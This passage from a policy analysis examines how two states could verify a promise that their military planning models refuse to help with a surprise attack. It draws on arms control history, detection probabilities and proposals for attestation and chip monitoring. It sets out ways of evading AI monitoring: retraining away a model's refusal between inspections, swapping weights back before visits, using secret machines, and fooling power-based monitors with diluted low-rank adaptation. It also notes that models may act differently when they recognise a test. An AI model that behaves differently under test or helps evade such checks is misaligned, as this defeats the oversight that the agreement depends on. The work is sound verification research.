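The IAEA's 2022 edition keeps the same conversion times. The goals applied to countries where the Agency had not yet ruled out secret nuclear work. They concerned "abrupt" diversion, in which a country takes enough material for a bomb within a short time. If a country instead takes small amounts over a longer period, inspectors have a chance to notice the losses adding up. B's retraining resembles abrupt diversion because one altered file can reach every headquarters on the same day.

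According to the 2001 glossary, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time, but in the first row it is at least three times as long. Cochran (2005), a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, called this puzzling in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. He thought a conversion time of seven to ten days was realistic, because Los Alamos seems to have made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He also thought a month was far too short for diplomacy, because the Agency's staff would still be writing their report to its Board of Governors, which would then have to report to the Security Council. In practice inspectors came less often than the goals required, because the Agency was short of resources and member countries resisted.

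A violation that takes about a week is therefore not new to arms control. But a country that has only low-enriched uranium would need months to make bomb parts, so the Agency has more time to notice if that country starts working toward a bomb. B has no equivalent early stage, because it has a capable planning model from the first day of the agreement and only the model's refusal prevents the forbidden use.

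### Eleven years over one missile

The United States had years of warning about the 9M729, the Russian cruise missile that ended the INF Treaty, but still responded late. American officials concluded that the missile could fly well over 500 kilometres, the range at which the treaty's ban began.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Russia probably begins secret development |
| 2007 or 2008 | Russia begins flight tests |
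| 2008 | The United States notices activity that raises concerns |
| Late 2011 | American officials begin to inform members of Congress |
| 2013 | The United States raises the matter with Russia |
| July 2014 | The State Department publicly accuses Russia |
| 2015 | Russia completes its flight tests |
| December 2016 | Russia apparently deploys the missile |
| 2 February 2019 | The United States gives notice of withdrawal |
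| 2 August 2019 | The withdrawal takes effect |

Most of these dates come from two American government accounts, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) and the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Sources differ on when the first test took place. FAS's *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty*, written just after the public accusation, puts the first launch in 2007, while CSIS's *9M729 (SSC-8)* dates the start of flight testing to 2008. The CSIS page also dates the first test-firing to July 2014, which cannot be right because the State Department announced that month that Russia had already tested the missile.

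American suspicions began about eight years before Russia apparently deployed its missile, and the public accusation came nearly two and a half years before. This easily met the timing condition, but the Trump administration did not announce work on a comparable American missile until December 2017, a year after the apparent Russian deployment.

The way Russia tested the missile caused part of the delay. The treaty allowed tests from a fixed launcher at any range if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Coats said that Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either test could pass as legal, and only someone who knew that both involved the same missile could see the violation. When the United States complained, Russia denied everything and asked how the Americans knew. It admitted that the missile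 existed only after Washington published its Russian designation in late 2017, and then said that its range was within the limit. In January 2019 it showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés. American officials stayed away, arguing that the canister could not show how far the missile flew.

American officials also disagreed about how much the missile mattered. James Mattis, Trump's first Secretary of Defense, wrote in early 2017 that it would not give Russia a "significant military advantage", according to the Congressional Research Service. If he was right, the timing condition did not apply to this violation. But Coats described the missile in late 2018 as a direct threat to most of Europe. *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes Ukrainian officials and other sources as saying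 that Russia fired it at Ukraine twice in 2022 and 23 times between August and October 2025. One flew more than 1,200 kilometres and hit a house near Lviv, where five people died. These strikes support the American claim about the missile's range, but they provide little evidence about whether a few battalions of it changed the balance with NATO.

Most of the eleven years between the first suspicions and the withdrawal were spent deciding what the evidence meant, arguing with Russia about it and choosing a response. A's response time of three days leaves almost no time for this, so it is plausible only for measures that A's government has prepared in advance and can order by itself, such as dispersing aircraft.

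### Evidence on retraining time

Based on DeepSeek's figures for V3, five days is a reasonable assumption for retraining and checking a model. Cost would not stop B either, since the final round of V3's training cost only about $10,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price for chips.

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements deal with activities slower than retraining. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concentrate on large initial training runs and add that agreements may later have to cover the retraining of finished models. They also consider AI systems designed to refuse to violate international agreements, which is close to the promise between A and B. They thought this was probably feasible for the systems of 2024 after a few years of research. Even if that research produced a dependable refusal, B could remove it within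 a week.

### The chance of detection in time

Suppose that inspectors visit B every *I* days, and that an inspection has a probability *p* of detecting a violation that is under way. B starts at a random moment between two visits. A's window for useful detection lasts *d* − *r* days. If that window is no longer than the gap between visits, the probability that a visit falls inside it is (*d* − *r*)/*I*, so

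chance of timely detection = *p*(*d* − *r*)/*I*.

With *d* = 5, *r* = 3, *I* = 30 and *p* = 0.9, the chance of detecting a violation in time is 0.9 × 2/30 = 0.06, or 6 per cent. The 0.9 is optimistic, since it is the level that the IAEA calls "high" when it plans checks on nuclear material. Even inspectors who never missed a violation would raise the chance only to just under 7 per cent, because 14 times out of 15 nobody visits during the two days that matter.

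Even 6 per cent is probably too high. During the first two days, B's engineers are still working on a copy, and all 200 models in the headquarters refuse as they should. Inspectors who tested only those models would find nothing wrong. To detect the violation in time, they would have to find the copy, which could be on any suitable machine in the country.

B also has no reason to start at random. If it knows the inspection dates, it can begin as soon as the inspectors leave, and the chance of timely detection is then zero. It could even pass the next inspection. The IAEA's list of ways a country might hide a diversion includes borrowing nuclear material from another plant to fill the gap while inspectors are present. Moving plutonium between plants is difficult and risky, but B could get the same effect by loading the original weights the evening before a visit and removing them the day after.

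The result is also very sensitive to the response time. If A's government spent two extra days deciding whether to believe its inspectors, *r* would equal *d* and the chance would again be zero, no matter how often the inspectors came.

The formula also gives a low chance of timely detection for plutonium metal. With a conversion time of seven to ten days, monthly inspections and the same 90 per cent detection rate, the chance is 12 to 21 per cent if governments can respond in three days, and zero if they need weeks, as Cochran expected.

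A ten-year missile programme is different because the violator has to stay hidden for so long. Suppose that the other side needs 700 days to respond. It then has 3,650 − 700 = 2,950 days in which detection would be useful, enough for 98 looks at intervals of 30 days. Suppose also that satellites and other sensors are poor, so that each look has only a 5 per cent chance of revealing the programme. If the looks are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

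1 − 0.95⁹⁸ ≈ 0.993,

or about 99 per cent.

The looks would not be fully independent, since a country that can deceive a satellite in March can probably do so again in April. Over ten years this matters less than one might expect. Suppose the violator is equally likely to be very good at hiding, so that each look has a 1 per cent chance of detecting it in time, or fairly careless, so that each has a 9 per cent chance. The overall chance of timely detection is still about 81 per cent.

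Training a large new model is much more like the missile programme than like retraining when it comes to detection. DeepSeek's V3 took about eight weeks to train, and A needs three days to respond, so A would have about 53 days to detect a similar run. At least one monthly inspection always falls within that period, and usually two do.

| Violation | Days until it brings a benefit | Days needed to respond | Detection per monthly look | Chance of timely detection |
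|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining a model | 5 | 3 | 90% | 6% |
| Training a large new model | 56 | 3 | 90% | 97% |
| Developing a new missile | 3,650 | 700 | 5% | 99% |

This helps explain why researchers concentrate on large training runs, which monthly inspections could plausibly catch. For retraining, only more frequent checks would help much. Weekly inspections would raise the chance of detection from 6 per cent to 26 per cent, and continuous attestation could in principle eliminate the gaps between checks.

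Milburn and Watman called verification adequate if the chance of timely discovery was high enough to deter a significant violation. A 6 per cent chance would not deter a government that had already decided on war. It might have more effect on one that only wanted to keep the option open, because that government would have to hide the altered models for months or years and could expect serious trouble if an inspector ever found them. Discovery on day 30 would tell A what B had done, but too late to serve as a warning. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws this distinction between information and warning for large training runs.

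### Whether B has to test its models first

These calculations assume that B is ready to benefit on the fifth day. That may be too early, because B's generals would probably want to rehearse with the changed software before going to war with it. If B held a 30-day trial, *d* would rise from 5 to 35 and the chance of timely detection from 6 to about 91 per cent, as long as B did not swap the original weights back for the inspection.

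American planners relied on this kind of caution in 1979. One worry about SALT II was the SS-20, a Soviet intermediate-range missile that the treaty did not count. It consisted of the first two stages of the SS-16, a three-stage intercontinental missile, and used the same mobile launcher. The Soviet Union might have secretly stored third stages and added them in a crisis, very quickly turning many SS-20s into intercontinental missiles. To prevent this, the treaty banned producing, testing and deploying the SS-16. Milburn and Watman rated the remaining risk as nil, because the SS-16's last tests had all failed and the Soviet Union would have been relying on a virtually untested weapon. They used the same argument about the Backfire bomber, which needed refuelling in flight to reach the United States and return. Soviet crews would have to either practise refuelling where Americans could watch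 them or attempt it in wartime without practice.

Stored weights resemble those third stages because both are hidden additions that turn a permitted system into a forbidden one. But the third stages were harmless because they hadn't been tested, and B can test its weights on an isolated server. If B finishes the retraining and most of the testing in advance, it only has to load the file. That takes minutes on a machine that already runs the same kind of model, while A would still need three days to respond.

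The IAEA is already this pessimistic in setting its conversion times. It assumes that the country has built every plant it needs, rehearsed the process with dummy parts, and made and tested all the non-nuclear components of the bomb. If A were equally cautious, it would measure *d* from the moment B starts loading the weights, and no inspection schedule could then meet the condition.

Keeping such weights ready is harder than making them once. If B updates its planning model twice a month, a stored version soon falls behind the one its officers know. B must then repeat the retraining and testing with each update or accept fighting with an older model. Suppose it repeats the work 24 times a year and A has a 2 per cent chance of detecting each round, perhaps through an informer. If the rounds are independent, A has a 38 per cent chance of learning about the programme within a year and a 91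 per cent chance within five years. These chances would be lower if the same few trusted engineers did the work every time.

A permanent capability for breakout is therefore more like a missile programme than the five-day calculation suggests, and A might detect it. A would then know that B could remove the refusal within minutes, but not whether B meant to do so this month or at all. A could respond by keeping more of its forces dispersed all the time. But if B were planning one war on a set date, it could avoid most of the risk of detection by preparing a single set of weights shortly beforehand.

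### Mobilisation as a warning

An invading army also needs fuel, ammunition, field hospitals and many soldiers near the border. Russia spent months assembling these before it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Commercial satellites photographed the camps, and by early December 2021 American officials were warning of a possible offensive with up to 175,000 troops. Shortly before the first strikes, Ukraine moved many of its aircraft and mobile air defences away from their usual positions, and much of its air force survived. A has this response in mind, and Ukraine could make it without knowing anything about Russian software.

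The warning was still ambiguous. Russia had massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then withdrawn many of them, and it described the second build-up as exercises too. Several European governments doubted until the last days that Russia would attack. A would face similar doubts. If it dispersed its aircraft for every large exercise, its forces would wear out and its public might stop taking the alarms seriously.

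Mobilisation would help A to verify the commitment only if B retrained its models early in the mobilisation. If B needed 60 days to move its army into position and retrained its models on the first day, inspectors would probably find the change long before the attack. But B could instead mobilise for 55 days under the name of an exercise, using compliant models, and retrain them in the last five. By then A would be watching B's tanks, as it would have done without an agreement. Seeing the mobilisation makes A safer, but it does not make the commitment about AI easier to verify.

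Some attacks need little mobilisation. In February 2014 Russia took control of Crimea with special forces and troops from its existing naval base there. It announced a large exercise elsewhere on 26 February, and armed men seized the regional parliament early the next morning. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine struck several Russian air bases with 117 drones that it had smuggled into Russia in lorries. The operation took about a year and a half to prepare, and Russian intelligence apparently missed it. Ukraine was defending itself more than three years into a war, but a country could begin a war in the same way.

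The drone strike is more worrying for A because B's 10,000 drones can leave from many places at once. B's models would also contribute more to such a strike than to a slow invasion, since it requires assigning thousands of drones to targets and revising the plan as A's forces move. A would therefore tend to get the least warning of the attacks in which the models' refusal matters most.

### Response in kind

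If B removes the refusals from its models, A can remove them from its own just as quickly. During the Cold War, Milburn and Watman listed a similar response to Soviet cheating, which was to threaten a reciprocal violation limited to the kind of weapon under suspicion. They also thought the United States could act on reasonable suspicion, without the proof a court would demand, which would save time.

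The United States was slow to match Russia's missile violation. It tested a ground-launched cruise missile on 18 August 2019, 16 days after leaving the INF Treaty, but did not send a launcher for such missiles overseas until April 2024. In June 2019, NATO's defence ministers said that the alliance would "not mirror what Russia does" and did not want a new arms race, according to the Congressional Research Service. A, by contrast, would need no new weapons and no permission from allies. It could match B's violation in five days, or within minutes if it had stored weights of its own.

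Speed is of little use here because the commitment only stops A's models from helping to begin an attack. They could always help A defend itself and strike back, so removing their refusals after B has attacked adds nothing. When Russia deployed the 9M729, by contrast, the treaty barred the United States from having a weapon that it could have used in its own defence.

A also cannot recover what it has lost. In the earlier example of 300 mobile launchers, B's attack left A with 50 when its models complied, but A needed 100. Even if A retrained its models the next morning, it would still have 50.

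Before an attack, matching B would give A one new ability, having its models plan a first strike. A might want such a plan if it believed that B was about to attack and hoped to strike before B did. B would then have good reason to fear an attack from A. Both governments could have plans for a surprise attack ready within days, and each would know that it might lose most of its launchers if it waited. This resembles the race to load stored warheads that Smith feared under New START, but loading warheads takes weeks or months, and engineers could change the models in minutes. False alarms would make the race more dangerous. The IAEA usually sets the probability of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less when it analyses nuclear accounts. At 5 per cent, monthly inspections of B would produce a false alarm about once every 20 months, and if A responded to each one by removing its own refusals, the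 commitment would probably not last two years.

The threat of matching may still deter some violations. B also benefits from A's promise and would lose that benefit if A learned that B had cheated. A government that wanted altered models only as insurance might decide they were not worth the loss, but one that planned to attack within the week would not care, because it would expect A to retaliate whether or not A's models still had their refusals.

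## Measures that could lengthen warning or speed the response

Monthly inspections do little against retraining because B can complete it between two visits. The INF Treaty closed a similar gap at one Soviet missile factory by letting American inspectors live outside its gate.

The factory, at Votkinsk in the Urals, had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the permitted SS-25, which left in similar canisters and railcars. According to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the American government's official history of 1993, up to 30 Americans watched the gate and patrolled the perimeter day and night from July 1988. The treaty allowed this for up to 13 years. The inspectors could not go inside, but they could measure anything leaving that was big enough to hold a banned missile, X-ray the railcars, and have a canister of their choice opened eight times a year.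 Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a rocket-motor plant in Utah.

Every missile therefore had to pass the inspectors before it could go to an army unit. But the X-ray machine went into operation only at the end of March 1990, almost 21 months after the inspectors arrived. When a missile came out on 1 March, Soviet officials said the two sides had not yet agreed how to operate the machine. The railcar stood under American observation for eight days. The Soviets then opened the canister for a look, moved the missile out without an X-ray and sent two more after it the same day. The machine went into operation only after the American Secretary of State had protested and experts from both capitals had spent five days at the factory. The United States could tolerate a month of argument about a missile, but a month of argument about a server would be too long for A.

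Model weights are harder to monitor than missiles because they can leave a building over a network cable or on a drive in someone's pocket. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a data centre's network connection much as inspectors monitored the gate of the Votkinsk missile plant. A device on the connection would record a timestamped fingerprint of all data entering or leaving, and inspectors could later ask the operator to show that its declared work accounted for the traffic. The design is only schematic, and a portable drive would bypass it. Monitoring the machines that load the model would be better, because B has to load the altered weights somewhere before it can use them.

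*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposals for AI agreements, distinguishes between approval in advance, measures that catch forbidden work as it runs, and audits that expose false declarations afterwards. An audit that takes a month would come too late for A, which has only two days for useful detection.

### Attestation

Attestation would let A verify which model each of B's headquarters machines is running. When a machine starts, secure boot allows it to run only approved system software. That software computes a fingerprint of the weights, a short number that changes if any weight changes, and signs it with a secret key stored in the chip. A checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one B has registered.

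A pass proves only that this machine loaded the registered file, not that the model in the file refuses to plan an attack, that B's officers are giving it true information, or that B has no other machines. If the machines reported every hour, A could learn of a change within an hour. A missing report would also have to count as an alarm, or B could avoid detection by disconnecting a machine before altering it.

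*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six largely independent ways to check how a state uses its AI chips. One of them includes signed certificates of this kind. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced some of the necessary features, and the UK AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips would withstand an attack by a determined government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and its rival AMD's related technologies in 2024. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture.

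By the paper's figures, replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The commitment between A and B needs far fewer. If each of B's 200 planning models ran on an eight-chip server, B would need 1,600 secure chips, costing $48 million at the same price. Agreeing on who makes them would be harder, because A would not trust chips from B's factories and B would not put A's chips in its headquarters. The paper's alternative is to attach separate monitoring devices that both sides have examined, but nobody has yet built and tested such devices to the standard required.

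Inspectors could do some of this work without new chips. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that is years away. Resident inspectors could read the fingerprints with their own equipment, seal the servers and watch them with cameras. But they would have to work inside B's military headquarters, and B would worry about what else they saw.

Drones are more difficult because a drone that is switched off in a depot cannot report anything, and B would not want its drones transmitting in a war. A might get a fingerprint from each drone when it was charged, but this would leave gaps of days or weeks between fingerprints.

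### Records of chip use

A second approach is to monitor the chips for signs of retraining. Kimpson (2026) tested a version of this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a preprint of 24 November. A sensor clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia chip recorded the current while the chip was idle, answering requests or training a small model. Software learned how the current behaved during permitted work, without any examples of training, and raised an alarm when the current differed. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 short bursts of training among ordinary requests. The software detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds.

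That is easily fast enough for A. The weakness is that the alarm level depends on recordings of permitted work, which someone has to make on B's own chip. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of these recordings, the monitor stopped detecting one well-disguised form of hidden training. It still caught ordinary training, so a simple test would have suggested that it was working. Inspectors would have to be present when B made the recordings and later test the monitor with equally well-disguised training.

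In 2026, two other teams used the more usual method of showing the software examples of training, and identified training correctly 97 or 98 per cent of the time. In Kimpson's summary, detection fell to 43 per cent in one study, and to between 48 and 88 per cent in the other, against a diluted form of low-rank adaptation. Low-rank adaptation retrains a model with little computing power by adjusting a small add-on and leaving the original weights alone. An additional test in the second study brought detection back to at least 98 per cent. Kimpson did not try the diluted form, which B might well choose for removing a refusal.

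False alarms are another difficulty. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 1,600 chips would produce about 180 an hour, though the recordings were too short to measure the rate precisely. A real system could reduce the number by combining readings from many chips. An alarm also means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor reacted in the same way to training whose results the software threw away and to work that had nothing to do with AI.

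The larger problem is that B could retrain on chips that nobody is monitoring. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for projects that use thousands of chips for months, far more computing than retraining needs. They warn that a rule covering tens of AI chips would require inspectors to ensure that nobody had secretly assembled 100 gaming graphics cards, which have the computing power of about 33 AI chips. At that ratio, B could replace the 64 chips in the earlier example with fewer than 200 gaming cards. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are easier to set up, but Baker and colleagues expect them to be unreliable when only a few people need to know about a violation.

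*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would require developers to submit training on monitored clusters, along with all the code, to inspectors. It notes that a state might do forbidden research on a secret cluster and then use a monitored one for the large training run. B would not need the large run, since a small secret cluster is enough for everything it wants to do.

### A 14-day wait before updates

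A and B could also agree to give 14 days' notice before loading a new model. B would register the new version's fingerprint on day 0 and keep the old version running until day 14. Meanwhile, inspectors would test the new version, and attestation would show whether any machine had switched early. The Stockholm Document of 1986 set a precedent by requiring 35 countries to give 42 days' notice of exercises involving more than 17,000 troops.

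The effect depends on what B does. In the table, B has already retrained and tested the altered model, B's machines report every hour, and A still needs three days to respond.

| What B does | When A can learn of it | When B can use the altered model | Does A get its three days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers the altered model as an ordinary update and waits | During testing | Day 14 | Yes, if the tests expose it by day 11 |
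| Loads it early, and nothing prevents this | Within an hour | Immediately | Only if B needs three more days to prepare its attack |
| Tries to load it early, and a lock prevents this | Within an hour | Day 14, or when B defeats the lock | Yes, if the lock holds for just over three days |
| Runs it on a secret machine | Perhaps never | Immediately | No |

In the first row, A has 11 days for testing instead of two days in which an inspector might visit. If the tests have a 90 per cent chance of exposing the altered model, the chance of timely detection rises from 6 to 90 per cent. But a government planning a war would be foolish to hand the altered model to inspectors, so this row mostly covers carelessness, such as an update that accidentally weakens the refusal.

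The second row is more realistic. A required wait does not slow B down if B ignores it, and A may still respond too late. But A knows what happened, because any unregistered fingerprint is a violation, whatever B says about it. Without the rule, A could not tell which of B's many updates mattered.

Only the lock in the third row makes B wait. A related idea is to require several parties to sign before a training run can start, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no prototype exists and nobody has settled what happens if one party doesn't answer. B would never let A veto its military software. B would find a timer more acceptable, because it could load any registered file after 14 days even if A objected. Baker and colleagues describe a similar compromise, a licensing scheme in which a state approves its own requests but the other side can see them.

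Inspectors could slow the transfer of a model by sealing the servers and limiting incoming data to one megabyte a second. A 700-gigabyte model would then take about eight days to arrive. A low-rank add-on might be a thousand times smaller and take 12 minutes, so the limit would not stop B from using one.

B would want an exception for urgent repairs, but it could abuse almost any exception. The safest exception would let B return immediately to a version that had already completed the wait. B should not need an exception for when it is attacked, because the registered models already help with defence.

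The fourth row is the main gap. B could run the altered model in a basement, draft its opening strike there and send the plan to headquarters by courier, while all 200 registered machines kept reporting the right fingerprint. Baker and colleagues note that a state will cheat wherever it is least likely to be caught, so the weakest check determines the strength of the system. If A has a 99 per cent chance of noticing a change on a registered machine and a 2 per cent chance of finding a secret one, its chance of catching a careful violator is about 2 per cent. The wait also fails to catch a government that leaves its models unchanged and feeds them false reports of an attack.

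The courier does make B's attack harder, because staff at headquarters could not ask their own models to revise the plan as A's forces moved. To get continuous help, B would have to connect the secret machine to its command network or give many more people access to it, and either would give A's spies more to find.

### Behavioural tests and triggered inspections

A fingerprint does not show how a model will behave, so inspectors would also have to send the registered model forbidden requests. If they sent 1,000 and it refused them all, they could be 95 per cent confident that it would comply with fewer than 0.3 per cent of similar requests. That result would not cover other kinds of request, and models can behave differently when they recognise a test, so passing is weak evidence of how a model would behave in war.

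A would want to keep its questions secret, because B could otherwise train the model to refuse those and little else. B would want to protect its war plans, which A might use the test to extract if it could ask anything. Baker and colleagues suggest running the test on a secured computer that releases only a small amount of information, perhaps just "pass" or "fail". In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of such secure testing to be available soon, but not necessarily on chips that could resist a major government. They also thought the science of testing AI models was too young to establish many of the properties governments would care about. The tests might take hours or days, and the result would be valid only while attestation showed that the weights hadn't changed.

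When a sensor or a missing report raises an alarm, someone has to investigate, and treaties have often depended on a government being willing to make an accusation first. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections" on request, but Baker and colleagues note that no country has ever used one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think governments hold back when the suspect has a powerful protector, and they propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically. A doesn't have to fear a protector, since B is itself the rival, but it might still hesitate to accuse B during a crisis or a trade negotiation. An automatic rule would make the inspection routine.

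Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify* (2026), scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The INF Treaty scored 54, behind only the two START treaties. They conclude that depth of access and automatic triggers matter most, but they chose to give both factors extra weight in the score, so this is weak support for automatic triggers. They also expect AI agreements to rely on reporting and triggers, because states will find deep access to models and training data hard to accept. This would serve A and B poorly, because a trigger without access would alert A to a change but give it no way to find out what had changed.

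An inspection also uses up warning time. Inspectors who have to fly in, get permission and test a model could easily take two days. A should therefore begin the reversible parts of its response as soon as the alarm comes, and stop if the inspectors trace the alarm to a broken server.

### Promising something easier to observe

A and B might do better with a promise about something inspectors can see. They could promise, for example, that no weapon will fire without human authorisation, which is close to what Trump and Xi agreed at Shenzhen, according to the American account. If the authorisation is a step in the software, B can remove it as easily as it could remove a refusal. But B could build its drones so that the weapon has no power until a person closes a switch. Inspectors could take a few drones apart to check, and rewiring 10,000 would take many technicians weeks.

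This promise would give up most of the protection against a deliberate attack, since B's officers would close the switches when ordered. The switches would not slow the attack much either. If 200 officers each approved one drone a minute, they could release all 10,000 in 50 minutes. The promise would still help against an attack that nobody in B's government wanted, such as an agent exceeding its orders.

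A and B could instead restrict how they keep their drones. Suppose each stores its drones' warheads in a few guarded depots, and arming the whole force takes four days. Inspectors at the depot gates would notice warheads leaving on the first day, which would give A the three days it needs. The inspectors would watch heavy objects pass through a gate, as American inspectors did at Votkinsk, and would not need to know about B's models. They would also catch preparations that used a secret machine or no AI at all.

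The disadvantage is that B's drones would be just as slow to arm if A attacked first, so B would probably insist on keeping some of them ready. If B kept 500 armed, A would have to be able to withstand an attack by those 500 without warning. The rule also would not cover a strike with missiles or aircraft.

A and B would find it easier to accept a duty to give notice of exercises. Under the Stockholm Document, a country could not refuse inspectors at a large exercise, although it limited how often states in opposing alliances could inspect each other. Harahan counts only five challenge inspections in 1987. If A and B had to announce any gathering of more than 500 drones 42 days ahead, an unannounced one would be a violation that satellites could detect. A would be entitled to object without first guessing whether B was rehearsing for defence or attack. The rule would not cover drones that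 attacked from their ordinary bases.

### Preparing the response

A can also gain time by shortening its response. Suppose that B needs two days after loading the altered model to plan a strike and ready its forces, and that attestation alerts A after one hour. If A needs three days to respond, it will be more than a day late. If it can disperse its forces in 12 hours, it has about 35 hours to spare, which it could use to check whether the alarm is real.

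Before any alarm, A could stock fuel and spare parts at distant airfields, rehearse moving aircraft there, and authorise commanders to begin the move without a cabinet meeting. The two governments could also agree in advance that dispersing aircraft after an unexplained alarm is not a hostile act. B might still be nervous, but it would have less reason to treat the move as preparation for an attack.

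Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous evidence, ranging from requests for clarification and closer inspection to a temporary shutdown of the suspect's computers and partial penalties. A and B would need to set deadlines for these steps in hours. For example, B might have two hours to explain an alarm and 12 to admit inspectors, and missing either deadline would itself be a violation. B would probably refuse to switch off its planning models in a crisis, but it could more easily agree to reload their last registered version, which takes minutes and leaves its headquarters working.

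Penalties are harder to make useful. The paper's list for serious violations includes sanctions, export controls, matching the violation, and cyber or military attacks. Sanctions take months to hurt and would not stop an attack due in two days. They could still deter a government that wanted altered models only as insurance, particularly if both sides had agreed on the penalty beforehand. Partial penalties for repeated unexplained alarms could also discourage B from testing how many small breaches A would tolerate.

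An incident channel, like the one the United States and China agreed to set up in September, would let B explain an alarm quickly. B could lie, so its explanation should not delay A's dispersal. The channel is most useful when B tells the truth about a failed machine and A needs the details to confirm it. Agreed sensors help because A can tell B exactly which machine raised the alarm without exposing a spy or a secret satellite. It also helps if the people on the line know each other. Harahan reports that the American and Soviet team leaders in Utah settled minor problems at weekly meetings, while a joint commission in Geneva handled the larger ones.

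The most dependable protection is a force that can survive a surprise attack. In the earlier example, the ships that carried 120 of A's launchers protect A against a secret machine, a false report fed to an unchanged model, and an attack planned entirely by human officers. The ships are expensive and do not protect A's cities or fixed bases. But A can build them without B's permission and know they are there without trusting any sensor in B's headquarters.

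## How much undetected cheating is acceptable

Even with attestation, resident inspectors and a 14-day wait, A could never be sure of catching B in time. Governments that signed the older treaties faced the same doubt and had to decide how much undetected cheating they could accept. One way to decide is to ask what chance of getting caught would deter a government from cheating.

### The chance of detection that deters

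Suppose that B gains *G* if it cheats without A noticing, loses *L* if A catches it in time, and gets zero if it complies. If the chance of timely detection is *p*, B can expect (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* from cheating. This is negative, and a calculating government therefore complies, when

*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 10 and *L* = 40, the probability of detection must exceed 10/50, or 0.2, to deter B. If B would lose only 2 from A's response, the threshold rises to 10/12, or about 0.83. A government that responds weakly therefore needs much better monitoring to deter the same violation. This difference shows numerically why Iklé's question about what happens after detection matters.

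*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same rule and compares it with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Because a passenger who doesn't pay saves the fare but risks the fine, inspectors should check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine. If the fare were 3 euros and the fine 60, they would have to check one passenger in 20. Munich's real figures roughly fitted the rule, but the fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus thinks one reason is that habitual fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors before being checked.

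In the example of A and B, monthly inspections gave a 6 per cent chance of timely detection. That would deter B only if *L* were nearly 16 times *G*. Dewey complained that American officials in the SALT years assumed the mere possibility of detection would deter violations. By this formula, they were right only about violations from which the Soviet Union stood to gain little, or to lose a great deal if they were detected.

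The formula makes the strong assumptions that B's government coolly weighs average results and that A knows what B stands to gain and lose. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, points out that earlier models assumed that both sides had this knowledge, and tries to do without it. A wrong estimate can change the threshold a lot. If *L* is 40 but A has underestimated *G*, which is really 100, the threshold is 71 per cent instead of 20. The formula also counts late detection as no detection, so it understates the deterrent effect on a government that wants altered models only as insurance.

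Giving compliance a value of zero is also questionable, because complying is dangerous if the other side is cheating. Suppose that B counts this danger as a loss of 5 and believes that cheating would remove it. B then complies only if it expects to lose more than 5 by cheating, and the threshold rises from 0.2 to (10 + 5)/50 = 0.3. Baker (2023) warns of this effect in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, writing that when verification is weak, states have less to fear if they cheat and also more reason to cheat first, in case the other side does.

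### Inspection games

Avenhaus's model belongs to a branch of game theory that studies inspectors with limited resources and the people they inspect. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious work on such "inspection games" in the early 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

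One of the first models, by the mathematician Melvin Dresher, gives an inspector *m* visits to spread over *n* periods. The other player can count the visits and violates at most once. A visit in the same period catches the violation, but once the inspector has used up the visits, the violator can act freely. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves a more general version. If a successful violation is worth 1 and getting caught costs 1, the violator's expected gain under best play by both sides is

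C(*n* − 1, *m*) / [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)],

where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* things from *n*. With three visits in 12 months the gain is 165/299, or 0.55. With seven visits it is 330/3,302, or 0.10.

The inspector does better by publicly committing to a random schedule, a result that von Stengel traces to Michael Maschler's work in the 1960s. The other player then complies as long as any visits remain. That player may know how likely a visit is on any day but must not know the dates. A random schedule would help A, whose inspectors otherwise come on dates that B knows.

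Suppose that A's inspectors are equally likely to visit on any day, that they notice nine in ten violations when they do, and that detection would be useful to A only within the next two days. To have a 20 per cent chance of timely detection, they would have to visit every eight or nine days on average. For an 83 per cent chance, they would have to visit on about two days in every three. Even these figures assume that they could find the altered copy while B's engineers were still working on it.

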